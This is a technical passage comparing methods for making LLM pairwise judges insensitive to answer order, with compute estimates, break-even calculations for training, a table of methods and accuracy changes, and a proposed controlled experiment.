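Judging both orders takes two passes but doesn't always double the compute. Suppose the instructions take 200 tokens, the question 50 and each answer 200. Suppose also that a pairwise judge generates 500 tokens of reasoning, about as many as J1's pairwise judges, and a separate scorer generates 350 per answer (J1's scorer generates 300–400).

With prefix caching, the program reuses its work on opening text that several prompts share. Both orders begin with the same instructions and question, so the second pass has to read only the 400 tokens of the answers, whose order has changed. The calculation below treats cached tokens as free and assumes that writing a token costs five times as much as reading one.

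| Procedure | Tokens read | Tokens written | Relative cost | Relative cost if the judge writes only one token per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, one order | 650 | 500 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pairwise, both orders | 1,050 | 1,000 | 1.92 | 1.62 |
| Separate scores | 650 | 700 | 1.32 | 1.01 |

When a judge writes out its reasoning, that reasoning takes most of the compute, so judging the second order takes almost as much compute as judging the first. The second order adds much less compute if the judge doesn't reason, especially if its instructions are long. With 1,000 tokens of instructions and a one-token verdict, it adds only 28%.

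Set-LLM and similar masked designs use as many input and output tokens as a single pairwise pass, so their relative compute is 1.00 at the same numerical precision. But exact invariance may require 32-bit arithmetic. If that takes twice as long as the usual 16-bit arithmetic, one invariant pass takes as long as judging both orders with an ordinary model.

PINE also makes one pass, but in Wang and colleagues' unoptimized implementation, that pass took about twice as long as an ordinary judge's, or about as long as judging both orders. With 20 documents instead of two answers, it took about eight times as long as an ordinary model's. PINE needed little extra memory, and a 70B model ran on the same three GPUs with or without it.

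A developer can run the judge on both orders at the same time with standard software, so the second order doesn't have to make users wait longer. PINE adds time within a single pass, which the developer can't split this way.

When a judge picks the best of several answers from one prompt, covering every order takes k! passes for k answers, which is 24 for four answers and 120 for five. On ARC-Challenge, the majority vote with Gemma 2B took 8,621 seconds and Set-LLM took 365. Rotating the list so that each answer appears once in each position takes only k passes, but the result can still depend on the starting order.

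### When training pays for itself

Training a judge to work in one order saves the second pass on every later comparison. The number of comparisons needed to recover the training cost is

break-even number = training cost / saving per comparison.

In the worked example, judging a pair in one order takes 3,150 units of compute and judging it in both orders takes 6,050, where one unit is the compute needed to read one token. Judging in one order therefore saves 2,900 units per pair.

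J1's training data contain 22,000 pairs. Shown in both orders, they give 44,000 prompts, and the judge samples five outputs for each. Using the same token counts and one pass through the data:

- Generating the 220,000 outputs costs about 0.58 billion units.
- Updating the model costs about 1.01 billion. This assumes that each output and its prompt, 1,150 tokens in total, cost three times as much as reading for the update itself, plus one reading by the frozen copy of the model that limits how far training can move it.

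The total is 1.59 billion units, so the training saves more compute than it uses after about 550,000 comparisons. RewardBench has about 3,000 pairs, so a developer would have to run it more than 180 times to reach that number. Reinforcement learning could reach it much sooner, because a large run that compared eight new answers with a reference for each of 20,000 prompts would make 160,000 comparisons.

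This counts all the training compute as spent on removing position bias, although J1's training also made the judge more accurate. A developer who would train the judge anyway can add the consistency reward with almost no extra compute. However, J1's 8B judge still changes its verdict on 28.7% of PPE Correctness pairs when the answers are swapped, so running it once is less consistent than judging both orders.

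The measured times for Set-LLM give a lower break-even number. Its two training stages took 10,911 seconds for Gemma 2B on one GPU. An ordinary run took 0.305 seconds per ARC-Challenge question, and a Set-LLM run took 0.312. If judging a pair took as long as answering one of these questions, Set-LLM would save 0.298 seconds per pair compared with running both orders, and would break even after about 37,000 pairs.

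Both times are for 32-bit arithmetic. If an ordinary model runs twice as fast in 16-bit, judging a pair in both orders takes 0.305 seconds, and Set-LLM never breaks even on pairs. With four options and 24 orders, it would still break even after about 3,200 questions.

### The methods side by side

The next table lists the compute required and the measured changes in accuracy. The swap augmentation row covers the three studies that trained a judge with and without swapped copies. The row for PA-GRPO, which rewards correctness and agreement separately, uses the average over four benchmarks from Zheng and colleagues. The guarantee for the architectural methods assumes that each answer keeps its label when it moves.

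| Method | Guaranteed order-invariant? | Cost per pair | Training | Access needed | Accuracy change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probabilities from both orders | Yes | 2 passes | None | Probabilities | +0.9 to +9.2 over one order |
| Combining verdicts from both orders | Yes, if disagreements count as ties | 2 passes | None | Any judge | About 0 over one order, with half credit for ties |
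| Rescaling probabilities | No | 1 pass | None, but needs sample pairs | Probabilities | −1.3 to +7.3 over one order |
| Swap augmentation | No | 1 pass | Supervised | Weights | +0.2 to +5.0 over training without swapped copies |
| Distilling both orders into a small student | No | 1 small pass | Supervised, with two teacher calls per pair | Teacher's outputs | −8.2 to +3.5 against the averaged teacher |
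| J1's consistency reward, 8B | No | 1 pass | Reinforcement learning | Weights | −0.5 and +1.2 over the ordinary reward |
| PA-GRPO | No | 1 pass | Reinforcement learning | Weights | +0.5 to +3.7 over ordinary GRPO |
| Separate scores | Yes | 2 shorter passes | Optional | Any judge | −2.5 to +3.2 against pairwise J1 |
| Hidden candidates, no training | Yes, apart from rounding | 1 pass | None | Weights and attention code | −12.5 and −4.8 against averaging, on reasoning pairs |
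| Set-LLM | Yes, apart from rounding | 1 pass, in 32-bit | Supervised | Weights and attention code | +0.3 to +2.2 against voting, on two-option questions |
| PINE | Yes, apart from ties and rounding | About twice the time of 1 pass | None | Weights and attention code | +4.4 and +4.8 against averaging on reasoning pairs, +0.8 and +0.2 overall |

The figures in the last column aren't comparable across methods, because each study used different models, tests and baselines. For example, PA-GRPO's gain of 3.7 points is over a judge already trained with reinforcement learning, while the gain of 9.2 points from averaging is over an untrained model with an extreme position bias.

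### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests all the methods on one judge with equal compute. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* comes closest because it gave each ordering scheme the same number of reads. However, it varied the order of scores in a rubric and included no trained or modified judges.

An equivalent test for pairs would start from one open-weight model and give every method the same training pairs and the compute of two ordinary passes per comparison. As a control, the model would judge the same order twice with random sampling, to separate the benefit of swapping the answers from that of a second sample. Methods that need only one pass could use the remaining compute for another sample or a larger model. Researchers would report average accuracy and the share of pairs judged wrongly in both orders, and measure running time at the numerical precision each method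 needs.

A test set would need about 3,900 pairs to detect a two-point difference in accuracy between two methods with 80% power, if exactly one of them is correct on 20% of pairs. JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, but PPE Correctness has 12,700, which would be enough.
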